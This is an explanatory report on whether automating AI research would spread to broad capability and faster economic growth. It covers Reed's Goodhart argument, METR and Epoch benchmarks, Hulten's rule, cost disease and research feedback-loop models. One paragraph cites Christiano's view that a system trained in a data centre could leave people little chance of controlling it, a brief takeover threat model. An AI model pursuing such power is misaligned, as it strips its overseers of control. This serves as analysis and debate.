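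Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the clean division between narrow and broad is a simplification. They think AI is more likely to advance quickly on everything that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and some of chemistry. Breakthroughs in computational chemistry might then lead to new materials while progress in messier fields remained slow. Such an acceleration would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

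### Training on answers that a computer can check

The main reason to expect skill at AI research to carry over less and less to other work is the way companies now train their models. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give the model a problem, such as a faulty program to repair, and it writes many attempted solutions. Software marks each attempt right or wrong by running the program's tests or comparing the result with a known answer. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce text like the successful attempts, and the process repeats with other problems.

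Salvaggio credits this method with much of the improvement in models' coding and mathematics that users noticed in early 2025. It also makes models write more, because trying several approaches to a problem raises the chance of a correct answer.

Code and mathematics suit training by trial and error because answers can be checked quickly and automatically. A program passes or fails its tests in seconds, so a model can make thousands of attempts a day without supervision. A legal strategy may take two years to succeed or fail, the result may depend more on the judge than on the strategy, and nobody can run the same trial a thousand times. Forecasting falls in between. Every question eventually gets a definite answer, but a developer has to wait for it or train on old questions whose answers the model may already have read.

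In April 2026 Epoch AI compared progress on four measures before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. On three of the measures, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, also a coding test, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not concentrated on training for those conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of older results for this test, so it could have missed a change. Even so, the result counts against the idea that practice at programming improves everything else, because the gains did not clearly reach a slightly unusual kind of programming.

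### Reed's argument that broad skill needs deployment

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) generalizes from this pattern to argue that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that outperforms people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects a laboratory cut off from the world to get ever higher scores on its own tests without a matching gain in useful ability.

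Reed's argument starts from the claim that skill needs practice. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, yet they could not practise law and often lost at noughts and crosses. Reed also points to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic marking. Mechanize says each environment takes one engineer about a week and corrects a single failure observed in a leading model. If skills carried over freely between tasks, AI companies would have little reason to buy training for them one at a time.

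However, a company in a race might pay for targeted practice even if general progress would deliver the same skill a year later. Models have also improved at many things that nobody singled out for practice. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, notes that GPT-6 cannot do a video editor's job but is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. The comparison does not separate the effects of practice from those of larger models and more text, but it suggests that Reed's first step is too strong if it means that skills improve only through direct practice.

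Next, Reed argues that most work leaves no record that a model could practise on. Programmers have put vast numbers of programs on the internet, and a program is the work itself. For most other occupations, the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Reed guesses that without the internet, getting AI to code as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and argues that most occupations are still in the position coding would have been in.

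This argument is more convincing for some occupations than for others. A hostage negotiator's judgement leaves almost no record, while an insurance company has decades of claims files that show what its staff decided and what each claim eventually cost. AI companies do not own such records, but Reed accepts that customers could share them and expects the holders of good data to have more bargaining power than they realise. For much office work, then, the obstacle is access to existing data, which a company can buy or negotiate for, and that is a smaller obstacle than having no data at all.

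Reed gives two reasons to doubt that AI researchers could simulate the missing practice. The first is that they could not tell whether the simulation was any good. This problem already arises in programming. On SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A laboratory trying to train a better politician or restaurant manager would have a much worse grader, and no voters or diners to correct it.

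The second reason is that people reveal what they want by choosing, so data on whether they want a new product do not exist until someone offers it to them. An AI in a data centre could not obtain those data any earlier, however intelligent it was. Reed draws here on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that a market gathers knowledge that no single planner has.

That is probably true, but it isn't enough to support Reed's conclusion. Good restaurateurs don't know what the neighbourhood will like either, so they open with a reasonable guess and change the menu. An AI system would only have to adjust as fast as they do, which is much easier than knowing the answer in advance. The argument also applies only to work whose success depends on what other people want. Reed doubts, for example, that an isolated data centre could cure Alzheimer's disease, and the missing facts there are about biology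 and have to be found by experiment.

If Reed's argument holds, AI systems need to be deployed to become broadly capable, although broad capability is supposed to come first in the economic route. Slow adoption would then hold back the technology as well as its effects. An AI company could avoid depending on customers by building its own factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed thinks this may well happen, but it would be expensive and move at the speed of ordinary business.

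Reed's argument works well against the idea of a data centre that improves in isolation and then surprises everyone. It works less well against a company that sells its models to thousands of businesses while its research accelerates, because that company gets a steady supply of real problems, at least from customers who agree to share them. Reed still thinks that superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in fifty years.

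### Learning faster from less

Several people replying to Reed agree that data are scarce but deny that AI will always need so much. A new employee can learn most jobs in a few months from a handful of examples. If AI researchers found a training algorithm that learned as efficiently, the shortage of data would matter much less. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement is useless if there are no relevant data. He is right about that case, but it is unusual, because most jobs come with a manual, some past examples and a colleague who points out mistakes.

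A related reply is that AI could learn on the job. Today's models do most of their learning before release, but a model that kept learning in use could be released knowing little about most trades and learn them as it worked. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could perfect such a method, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which version learned best, as evolution had when it produced human brains.

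Patel thinks a laboratory could find good enough substitutes. It could test how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. The results are easy to check, and the tests are meant to measure the ability to learn any subject.

Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work is probably the central question in this dispute. A video game gives the player feedback every few seconds, whereas a manager may wait a year to discover that a decision was bad, and may never find out why. An algorithm that researchers have tuned on games could learn quickly only where feedback is quick. But people can learn contract law and organic chemistry, even though human learning evolved without either. A way of learning can evidently work on problems very different from the ones that shaped it, though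 nobody knows how varied those original problems have to be.

Patel also cites the history of the field. Researchers designed the transformer, the structure behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. It then proved good at predicting text in general and at generating images. Methods for training reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding problems, and also proved useful elsewhere. But only the transformer's design carried over to images. Researchers still had to train a new model on pictures, which were plentiful. The history is good evidence that AI research produces general tools, but it doesn't show that the tools work where data are scarce.

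AI might also produce the data. Patel funded a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. This supports Reed less than it seems to, because the data improved mainly through better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, developed by researchers whose only expertise was machine learning. If AI can do these researchers' job, it can also improve the data.

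Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. To them, filtering looks like a one-time gain for a laboratory. They think that data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand, and that AI systems could help design new training environments. If AI did the Mechanize engineer's week of work in an hour, correcting failures one at a time would be a practical way to cover a large part of the economy. But each environment also needs a way to grade the work. AI could write a grader for calculating a tax bill, which has a right answer, but to grade how well a teacher calmed a difficult class, it would first have to know what a good teacher would have done.

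*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that a collection of specialised tools can be general even if no single tool is. It describes AI research as a network of such tools, which people increasingly combine into automated workflows. A language model that can understand a request and pick the right tool may be enough to make the collection general. This makes broad capability easier to achieve, but somebody still has to make the tools, and a tool for an occupation with poor records faces the same difficulties as a model.

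Many of these replies depend on AI researchers making a real advance in how machines learn. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts that they will. Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. That would make experiments far easier, but Lambert does not think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". As execution gets easier, good ideas become more valuable, and it isn't clear that AI will have them. Cunningham and colleagues also think it plausible that AI researchers will raise benchmark scores without finding out how to make models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. They add that a narrow system might find such a method while being optimized for a better score, and then narrow progress could quickly become broad.

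An earlier essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), gives a reason to think that big advances may need less originality than Lambert supposes. Several researchers had already seen the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before the transformer paper appeared in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If the field's most important design combined existing ideas, a tireless AI that has read the whole literature might find the next one. One example chosen in hindsight can't establish that, but AI has recently made many discoveries in mathematics by combining existing ideas.

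Another objection to Reed is that AI may not need every human skill to outcompete people. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have a mix of abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. His argument could hold even if Reed is right about restaurants, because the strategic route to power does not require AI to be good at most jobs.

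### The evidence in late 2026

Training on checkable answers has greatly improved AI's ability in mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. The gains have been largest where answers are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples to conjectures. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can come up with powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

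Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do those things, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works and can find out by trying it. This is a good argument that narrow capability could drive the feedback loop a long way, but it does not show that the results would spread. If anything, it makes a narrow acceleration easier to imagine. Mathematics is not a clean test of transfer either, because developers trained their models on it directly.

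METR has begun to test AI on work that is harder to score. Its test rates each task by how long people take to finish it, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. On the original tasks, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

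Neither task needs a robot, a customer or a private archive, so lack of access to such things does not explain the models' failures. The first failure is especially relevant to the hope that AI will build its own training environments, because designing a test of AI or a training environment involves deciding what counts as good work. But two tasks are a small sample, and METR's staff may have unusually high standards for tests of AI.

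A low score is also weak evidence about the pass-through, which depends on how fast a skill improves as algorithms get better. Models could be poor at judging arguments today and still be improving at it as fast as they improve at coding. To detect a shrinking pass-through, researchers would need scores from many generations of models on work that is hard to grade. Epoch AI would like to extend its analysis beyond programming and mathematics, but few tests cover a wide enough range of models to show a trend.

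Results from inside the AI companies suggest that skill carries over poorly even from tidy software tasks to untidy ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares two figures for the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The first is an estimate of a model's result on METR's test, based on its general capability score. The second comes from the companies' records of real work. The estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied.

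Part of that gap may come from the comparison, because the larger figure is extrapolated rather than measured directly, and researchers' choice of tasks may hide some of the progress, as with OpenAI's success rates. But a factor of 33 is large enough that a gap would remain even if the estimate were well off. The gap also appears within AI research itself, where the companies have more data and more reason to make their models useful than an accountancy firm or a school would.

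For paid work outside software, the evidence is much thinner, and for now is partly the impressions of people who use AI every day. Patel says that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. This is an opinion, but it is somewhat more credible because he expects superintelligence within four years and would presumably like to report the opposite. It is also consistent with the best evidence for acceleration, since METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled on well-defined tasks, and most jobs do not consist of those. If the share of progress that carries over to other work had halved over the same period, AI would have improved at that work no faster than before.

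A good test of the more hopeful view would be whether a model could learn to edit Patel's videos from a few weeks of correction, as a new employee might. Unlike solving another conjecture, this would show that the model could learn a skill from few examples and without automatic grading.

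## What automating one occupation does to the whole economy

If AI became far better than people at coding but at little else, its effect on the economy would depend first on how much of the economy is coding. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 1.69 million software developers in May 2025, with average pay of $148,100. Together they earned about $250 billion, or 2.3 per cent of the $10.8 trillion in wages earned by all American employees. Adding programmers, testers and web designers raises the share to 2.8 per cent, and adding everyone else in computing and mathematics, including help-desk staff and actuaries, raises it to 5.8 per cent. By comparison, registered nurses earned 3.2 per cent of all wages and managers about 15 per cent.

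The people whose work drives the feedback loop are a much smaller group. Computer and information research scientists, the official category closest to AI researchers, held 37,200 jobs and earned about 0.05 per cent of all wages. Many people who build AI have other job titles, and the figures leave out benefits, some bonuses and the self-employed. Even if the true share were ten times as high, it would be 0.5 per cent.

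Wages make up about 60 per cent of national income, so developers' pay comes to roughly 1.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, count by industry instead and put software at around 2 per cent of GDP. Their figure includes software companies' profits but leaves out developers who work for banks and hospitals. The arithmetic that follows uses 2 per cent, which is close enough to both measures.

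### From a share of costs to a gain in output

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 why this share matters. In an economy with efficient markets, a small improvement in one industry's productivity raises total output in proportion to the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For an occupation, the equivalent rule is

percentage gain in output ≈ share of costs × percentage gain in productivity

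If software developers became 1 per cent more productive, economic output would rise by about 0.02 per cent. Companies could produce the same software with 1 per cent fewer developers, and the people they released would produce about as much in other jobs as their old wages. Developers' wages total about 2 per cent of output, so the gain would be 1 per cent of that. For a small change, the estimate requires no other information about software, because in an efficient market the wage already reflects the value of one more hour of coding.

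AI might make coding a hundred times as productive, though, and then the result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far buyers shift from one thing to another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), software's share of spending stays at 2 per cent however cheap it gets, because people buy more in exact proportion to the fall in price. At an elasticity below 1, software and everything else are complements. A company still needs buildings and sales staff however much software it has, so software's share of its spending falls as software gets cheaper.

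Let s be coding's original share of costs and A the factor by which its productivity rises. Total output then grows by a factor of

A^s if the elasticity is 1

1 / (1 − s + s/A) if the elasticity is 0.5

With a 2 per cent share and a hundredfold gain, the first formula gives 100^0.02, or about 1.10, and the second gives 1/(0.98 + 0.0002), or about 1.02. The table shows the percentage gain in total output for other cases.

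| Rise in productivity | 2% share, elasticity 1 | 2% share, elasticity 0.5 | 50% share, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.4% | 1.0% | 33% |
| Tenfold | 4.7% | 1.8% | 82% |
| Hundredfold | 9.6% | 2.0% | 98% |
| Infinite | no limit | 2.0% | 100% |

When the elasticity is 0.5, the first doubling of developers' productivity yields about half of the possible gain. Because developers' work makes up only 2 per cent of all costs, infinite productivity raises output by a factor of just 1/(1 − 0.02), or about 2 per cent. Even if the work made up half of all costs, infinite productivity would only double output. The share of the economy affected therefore matters much more than the size of the productivity gain in one occupation. Doubling productivity across half the economy raises output by about sixteen times as much as making coding infinitely productive.

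These limits are lower than they need to be because the formulas assume that every other task keeps the same people and equipment. If the developers all moved to other jobs and did them as well as anyone else, infinitely productive coding would raise output by about 4 per cent instead of 2. With a 50 per cent share, output would quadruple if all the released people and equipment went into the other half of the economy. Programmers would need time to retrain as electricians, for example, so the lower figures are a better guide to the first few years and the higher ones to the long run.

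### Which elasticity is realistic

Jones and Tonetti use a general formula for infinite productivity, in which σ is the elasticity of substitution and output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinite software adds less than 1 per cent to GDP. They also consider infinite productivity in everything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they take to be half of paid work and a third of GDP. That adds about 19 per cent to GDP. If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, with no change in the stock of equipment, the model would give a gain of about 48 per cent.

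The answer is very sensitive to σ, the elasticity between tasks. At 0.75, infinite software adds about 6 per cent to output, and infinite productivity in cognitive work makes output 3.4 times as large. Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ on studies of how easily companies substitute machines for workers. Those estimates run from about 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model they set an upper limit on σ. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 and note that estimates range from below 1 to above it.

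Computers are the closest precedent for AI, so their history is probably the most useful evidence. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would produce this fall.

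AI could affect the economy differently from the computers of the 1990s, which could not take over a whole job. Spending on coding would be a good test. If the price of coding falls sharply and businesses still spend a rising share of their money on it, then coding is replacing other kinds of work, and the 2 per cent limit does not apply.

### Weak links and the cost disease

An elasticity below 1 means that the economy has weak links, which are essential tasks whose slowness limits total output however fast the other tasks become. Michael Kremer built an economic theory on this idea in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle was lost because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold, even though the other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares the economy to a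 car in which only some parts can handle 300 miles an hour.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, a co-author of both models above, applies the idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). He points out that an ordinary desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make anyone 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a talk, Jones explained radiologists' rising pay in the same way. Reading scans is only part of their job, and when a machine does that part quickly, the parts that only a radiologist can do become more valuable.

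Over time, weak links produce Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Tractors and fertiliser, for example, made food so cheap that agriculture is now a tiny part of GDP in rich countries, while schools and hospitals, where productivity grows slowly, have become a larger part. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

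The cost disease also explains why the gains in the table level off. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold gain in productivity cuts coding's share of spending from 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Hulten's rule still applies to the next small improvement, but the share is now so small that the improvement adds almost nothing. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimate that this shift of spending towards slow-growing industries took a total of 20 percentage points off American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014.

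Economic growth can stay ordinary even when machines do nearly all the work. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and people still earn about two-thirds of national income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. The simulation assumes that machines take on new tasks without getting better at the old ones. When Aghion and colleagues allow for both kinds of progress, growth can accelerate, and if machines can do every task, human labor no longer limits it.

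Jones and Tonetti looked for the same pattern in American history. They estimated how much productivity would have grown if businesses had never automated any task that people still did in 1950, but machines had improved as fast as they actually did. At least 87 per cent of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is rough, partly because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks had become automated in each decade, and it falls to 57 per cent if they assume a lower elasticity of 0.1. Either figure suggests that most of the benefit of machines came from using them for more kinds of work. A coding system that kept improving but could not do other kinds of work would miss most of that benefit.

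*Beware arguments from cost disease* (Coey, 2025) argues that AI could still transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards, even while the cost disease holds down total growth. Coey thinks it is more useful to ask how much AI raises productivity in each industry.

A small share of GDP can be a very large sum for one company. An AI company that took over half of American developers' work at their present pay would receive about $125 billion a year. But if rivals had equally good systems, competition would drive the price down, and with an elasticity below 1, total spending on coding would fall too. Automating coding could therefore give a company considerable economic power without noticeably raising national output, but only while it could keep its price up.

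### Automating research or automating everything else

A discovery can raise productivity in every industry, but in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research is less important to growth than people in the AI industry assume. They accept that a technology that automated all research and development (R&D) and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they claim the same technology would be worth more if people used it for ordinary work.

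Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is a breakdown of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Official estimates attribute only 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded R&D. Public R&D costs much less, but its benefits spread more widely, and they estimate that it contributed about the same amount. Together, the two account for 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

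Labour in general is a much bigger target for automation than R&D. One per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, which Erdil and Barnett estimate is around five times the effect of one per cent more R&D. Spending on labour in general is also about twenty times spending on R&D labour. An AI company looking for revenue has a further reason to prefer automating ordinary work, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to others rather than to the company that paid for it.

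Korinek and colleagues reach a similar result for the next few years. Even in their most extreme scenario, in which AI makes GDP 32 per cent higher by 2030, faster research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity, because research still depends on physical tasks and discoveries take years to accumulate. But they say this estimate is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation can speed each other up.

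Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research before it automated most other jobs. They went through fourteen tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. This is convincing for medicine, but the physical work in AI research is mostly building and running data centres, and AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. AI research may therefore be automated well before most office work, and laboratory science well after it.

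### Whether the data undercount research

One reply to Erdil and Barnett is that growth statistics miss much of what research contributes. If a company invents a better battery, its competitors copy the idea and its customers build new products around it, and the statistics may attribute the later gains to those other businesses. Because others get much of the benefit, companies would also spend less on research than is best for society, so their low spending would be weak evidence that research has little value.

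Erdil and Barnett answer this objection by generously assuming that research caused all the productivity growth that more labour and equipment cannot explain. Estimates by Bloom and colleagues (2020) then imply that 1 per cent more R&D spending raises output by about 0.3 per cent. That is more than twice Erdil and Barnett's own figure but only half the effect of 1 per cent more labour. Their answer works as a comparison of totals, because automating all work would be worth more than automating all research.

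This argument works less well as advice on where the first AI workers should go. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, enough AI labour to add 1 per cent to the whole workforce would add about 20 per cent to the research workforce. Spread across all jobs, that labour would raise output by 0.6 per cent. Put entirely into research, it would eventually raise output by about 2.2 per cent, even on their lower estimate of what research contributes. Some of that gain depends on laboratories and equipment, but if only half comes from labour, it is still about 1.1 per cent. Research would be the better use until there was so much AI labour that extra researchers mostly duplicated one another's work. However, the gain would take years to arrive and would go largely to companies other than the one doing the research, so the market might not put AI workers where they would do the most good.

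GDP also leaves out some of what people most want from research. Conversable Economist suggests that AI could improve well-being more through health than through growth, for instance if it gave the average person several more decades of healthy life. Much of that benefit would never appear in the figures that Erdil and Barnett use. It would be a very good reason to automate medical research, but it has little to do with who gains economic power.

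### Why companies may automate research first anyway

AI companies can choose which work to automate first, and they have several reasons to start with their own. AI researchers are very expensive, so replacing their labour pays even when the AI system costs a lot to run. The companies understand the work and own detailed records of how their staff do it. They don't need a regulator's approval to use an AI researcher, as they might for an AI doctor. Mistakes also do less harm than in surgery, because a failed experiment wastes some compute and one good idea can make up for many bad ones.

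An AI company also partly avoids the problem that Erdil and Barnett identify. A drug company's basic research may mostly benefit its competitors, but an AI company that finds a better training method uses it directly in its own products and can keep it secret for a while.

This is a good reply to their prediction about the order of events, and what has happened inside Anthropic and OpenAI supports it. It is a much weaker reply to their argument about economic value, because coding accounts for the same 2 per cent of the economy whether AI takes it over first or last. Starting with research makes a large difference to output only if the research produces something that changes the other 98 per cent.

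### What a cost share leaves out

Two industries of the same size can differ greatly in importance. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, which describes Baqaee and Farhi's work, notes that the American electricity industry has about the same sales as Walmart, roughly 3 per cent of GDP. Hulten's rule therefore gives them equal weight, which is reasonable for a small change. But a month without electricity would stop most of the economy, whereas if Walmart closed for a month, its customers would go to other shops.

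Under the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold rise in the output of a task with a 2 per cent share adds 1.8 per cent to total output, but a fall to a tenth of the original level cuts total output by about 15 per cent. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for effects of this kind almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s. By the same logic, Jones warns that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because someone who uses a superhuman coding system to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can do far more damage than the link's share of GDP would suggest.

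A more basic limitation is that the 2 per cent calculation treats software only as a product that gets cheaper, when developers also build tools that other people use. If AI helps developers build a system that can process insurance claims, the main economic gain comes in insurance, and its size depends on insurance's share of costs. The calculation for coding alone omits that gain. Similarly, if automated AI research led to a system that could do most office work, Erdil and Barnett would attribute nearly all of the resulting growth to broad automation. They would be right about where the growth took place, but the research would still have caused it.

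Korinek and colleagues' version of Hulten's rule shows what such a system would have to achieve:

gain in productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × saving each time

In the middle scenario for 2030, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. (The 0.45 is in logarithmic units and means that the cost of each task falls by about 36 per cent.) GDP rises by more, about 8 per cent, mainly because businesses also invest in more equipment. The formula does not include the speed of AI research. Faster research can raise the number of tasks that AI can do and the saving on each, but it adds little if few businesses use the resulting AI.

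Judging by past inventions, even a tool that spreads everywhere may not speed up growth. Over the last 150 years, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer each changed most kinds of work, and each began with a few engineers whose wages were a negligible part of GDP. Yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. One explanation, which Conversable Economist takes from Jones, is that growth would have slowed without these inventions.

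## When faster research could accelerate economic growth

The calculation for coding compares the economy before and after one improvement, so it leaves out the improvement's later effects. An AI system that helps design a better chip makes computing cheaper, and its developer can then train a better system for the same money. A richer economy, or just a richer AI company, can also buy more chips. If these effects are strong enough, a very small industry could keep raising the growth rate of the whole economy.

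Many kinds of research can help one another, but ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress just as it does inside a laboratory. Economists have recently begun to work out which effect would be stronger.

### Research sectors that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors. Progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Within each sector, later ideas take more effort to find than earlier ones.

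A network of two sectors shows how this works. The numbers below are invented. Each is the percentage by which a sector's yearly improvement rises when software or hardware gets 1 per cent better.

| | 1% better software | 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Software improvement per year | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Hardware improvement per year | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Neither software nor hardware can accelerate alone. If software became eight times better while hardware stayed the same, software's yearly improvement would be about 5.3 times as large (8^0.8). Because software itself would be eight times better, its percentage growth rate would fall by about a third. If hardware became four times better while software stayed the same, hardware's yearly improvement would only double, so its growth rate would halve.

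The result changes if software improves eightfold and hardware fourfold over the same few years. Software's yearly improvement then rises by a factor of 8^0.8 × 4^0.4, or about 9.2, and hardware's by 8^0.4 × 4^0.5, or about 4.6. Because 9.2 is more than eight and 4.6 is more than four, both growth rates rise by about 15 per cent, and the next eightfold and fourfold gains arrive sooner.

For a network of any size, the test is to put all these numbers into a grid, called the feedback matrix, and calculate its dominant eigenvalue. This is a single number for the strength of all the loops together, and growth accelerates when it exceeds 1. In the example it is about 1.08. With two sectors that are each too weak to accelerate alone, the test reduces to

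effect of software on hardware research × effect of hardware on software research > (1 − software's effect on itself) × (1 − hardware's effect on itself)

The left side is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so growth accelerates.

Automation matters because it strengthens the links. If people still did most of the research on chips, software's effect on hardware research might be 0.2 instead of 0.4. The left side would then be 0.08 and the eigenvalue about 0.97. Over the same eightfold and fourfold gains, software's growth rate would still rise by 15 per cent, but hardware's would fall by about 24 per cent, and software's growth would later slow for lack of better chips. Researchers at a software laboratory could therefore see a real but temporary acceleration.

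Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 per cent automation in the other sectors, it reached a singularity, where growth heads towards infinity, within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the result is better read as a prediction that growth would become very fast until something outside the model stopped it.

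The 5 per cent figure is striking because it suggests that AI would not have to take over most other research before growth took off. Full automation of software research is a much more demanding condition, though, and AI agents that cannot yet invent a good training method are some way from meeting it. Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough, which is far from certain. Bottleneck tasks stop limiting growth only if machines take them over, so in this model the speed at which AI spreads to other work matters as much as the speed of AI research.

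Anton Korinek, one of the paper's four authors, also led the work on Anthropic's economic scenarios, in which faster research adds very little by 2030. Most of the difference comes from the assumptions. In the Anthropic model, a one-time increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas but does not permanently raise its growth rate, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot produce an explosion. The model also stops in 2030, before a six-year process that began now would finish. Its small estimate is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth.

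### Revenue that buys more compute

Money provides another loop, because a more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for the compute to build the next one. Customers also generate data, which can improve the next model. When Cunningham and colleagues add these effects to their model, the condition for acceleration becomes

loop through algorithms + loop through revenue and training compute or data + loop through revenue and research compute > 1

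The estimate for the algorithmic loop, based on the engineers' self-reports, was a little under 0.6. Nobody has published good figures for the other loops, so this example assumes that 1 per cent more training compute eventually raises a company's revenue by 0.3 per cent, and leaves out any contribution from data. The loop through training compute then adds 0.3. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency would also raise revenue by 0.3 per cent if it improves a model as much as 1 per cent more compute does. If the return to research is about 1 and compute accounts for half of it, the loop through research compute adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total is about 1.05, just over the threshold.

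A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips could therefore accelerate once it generates revenue to buy more chips. This depends on compute growing in step with revenue, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. It also takes longer, because companies have to sell the product, collect the money and install the hardware. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that wider loops like this could still transform society, but over five to twenty years instead of a few months.

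Anthropic's accounts already show parts of the loop. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Most of it came from customers who pay by the amount of text and code the models process. But *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss.

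Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss came from buying compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had made $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on compute, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can pay for that only if revenue keeps growing very fast or investors make up the difference.

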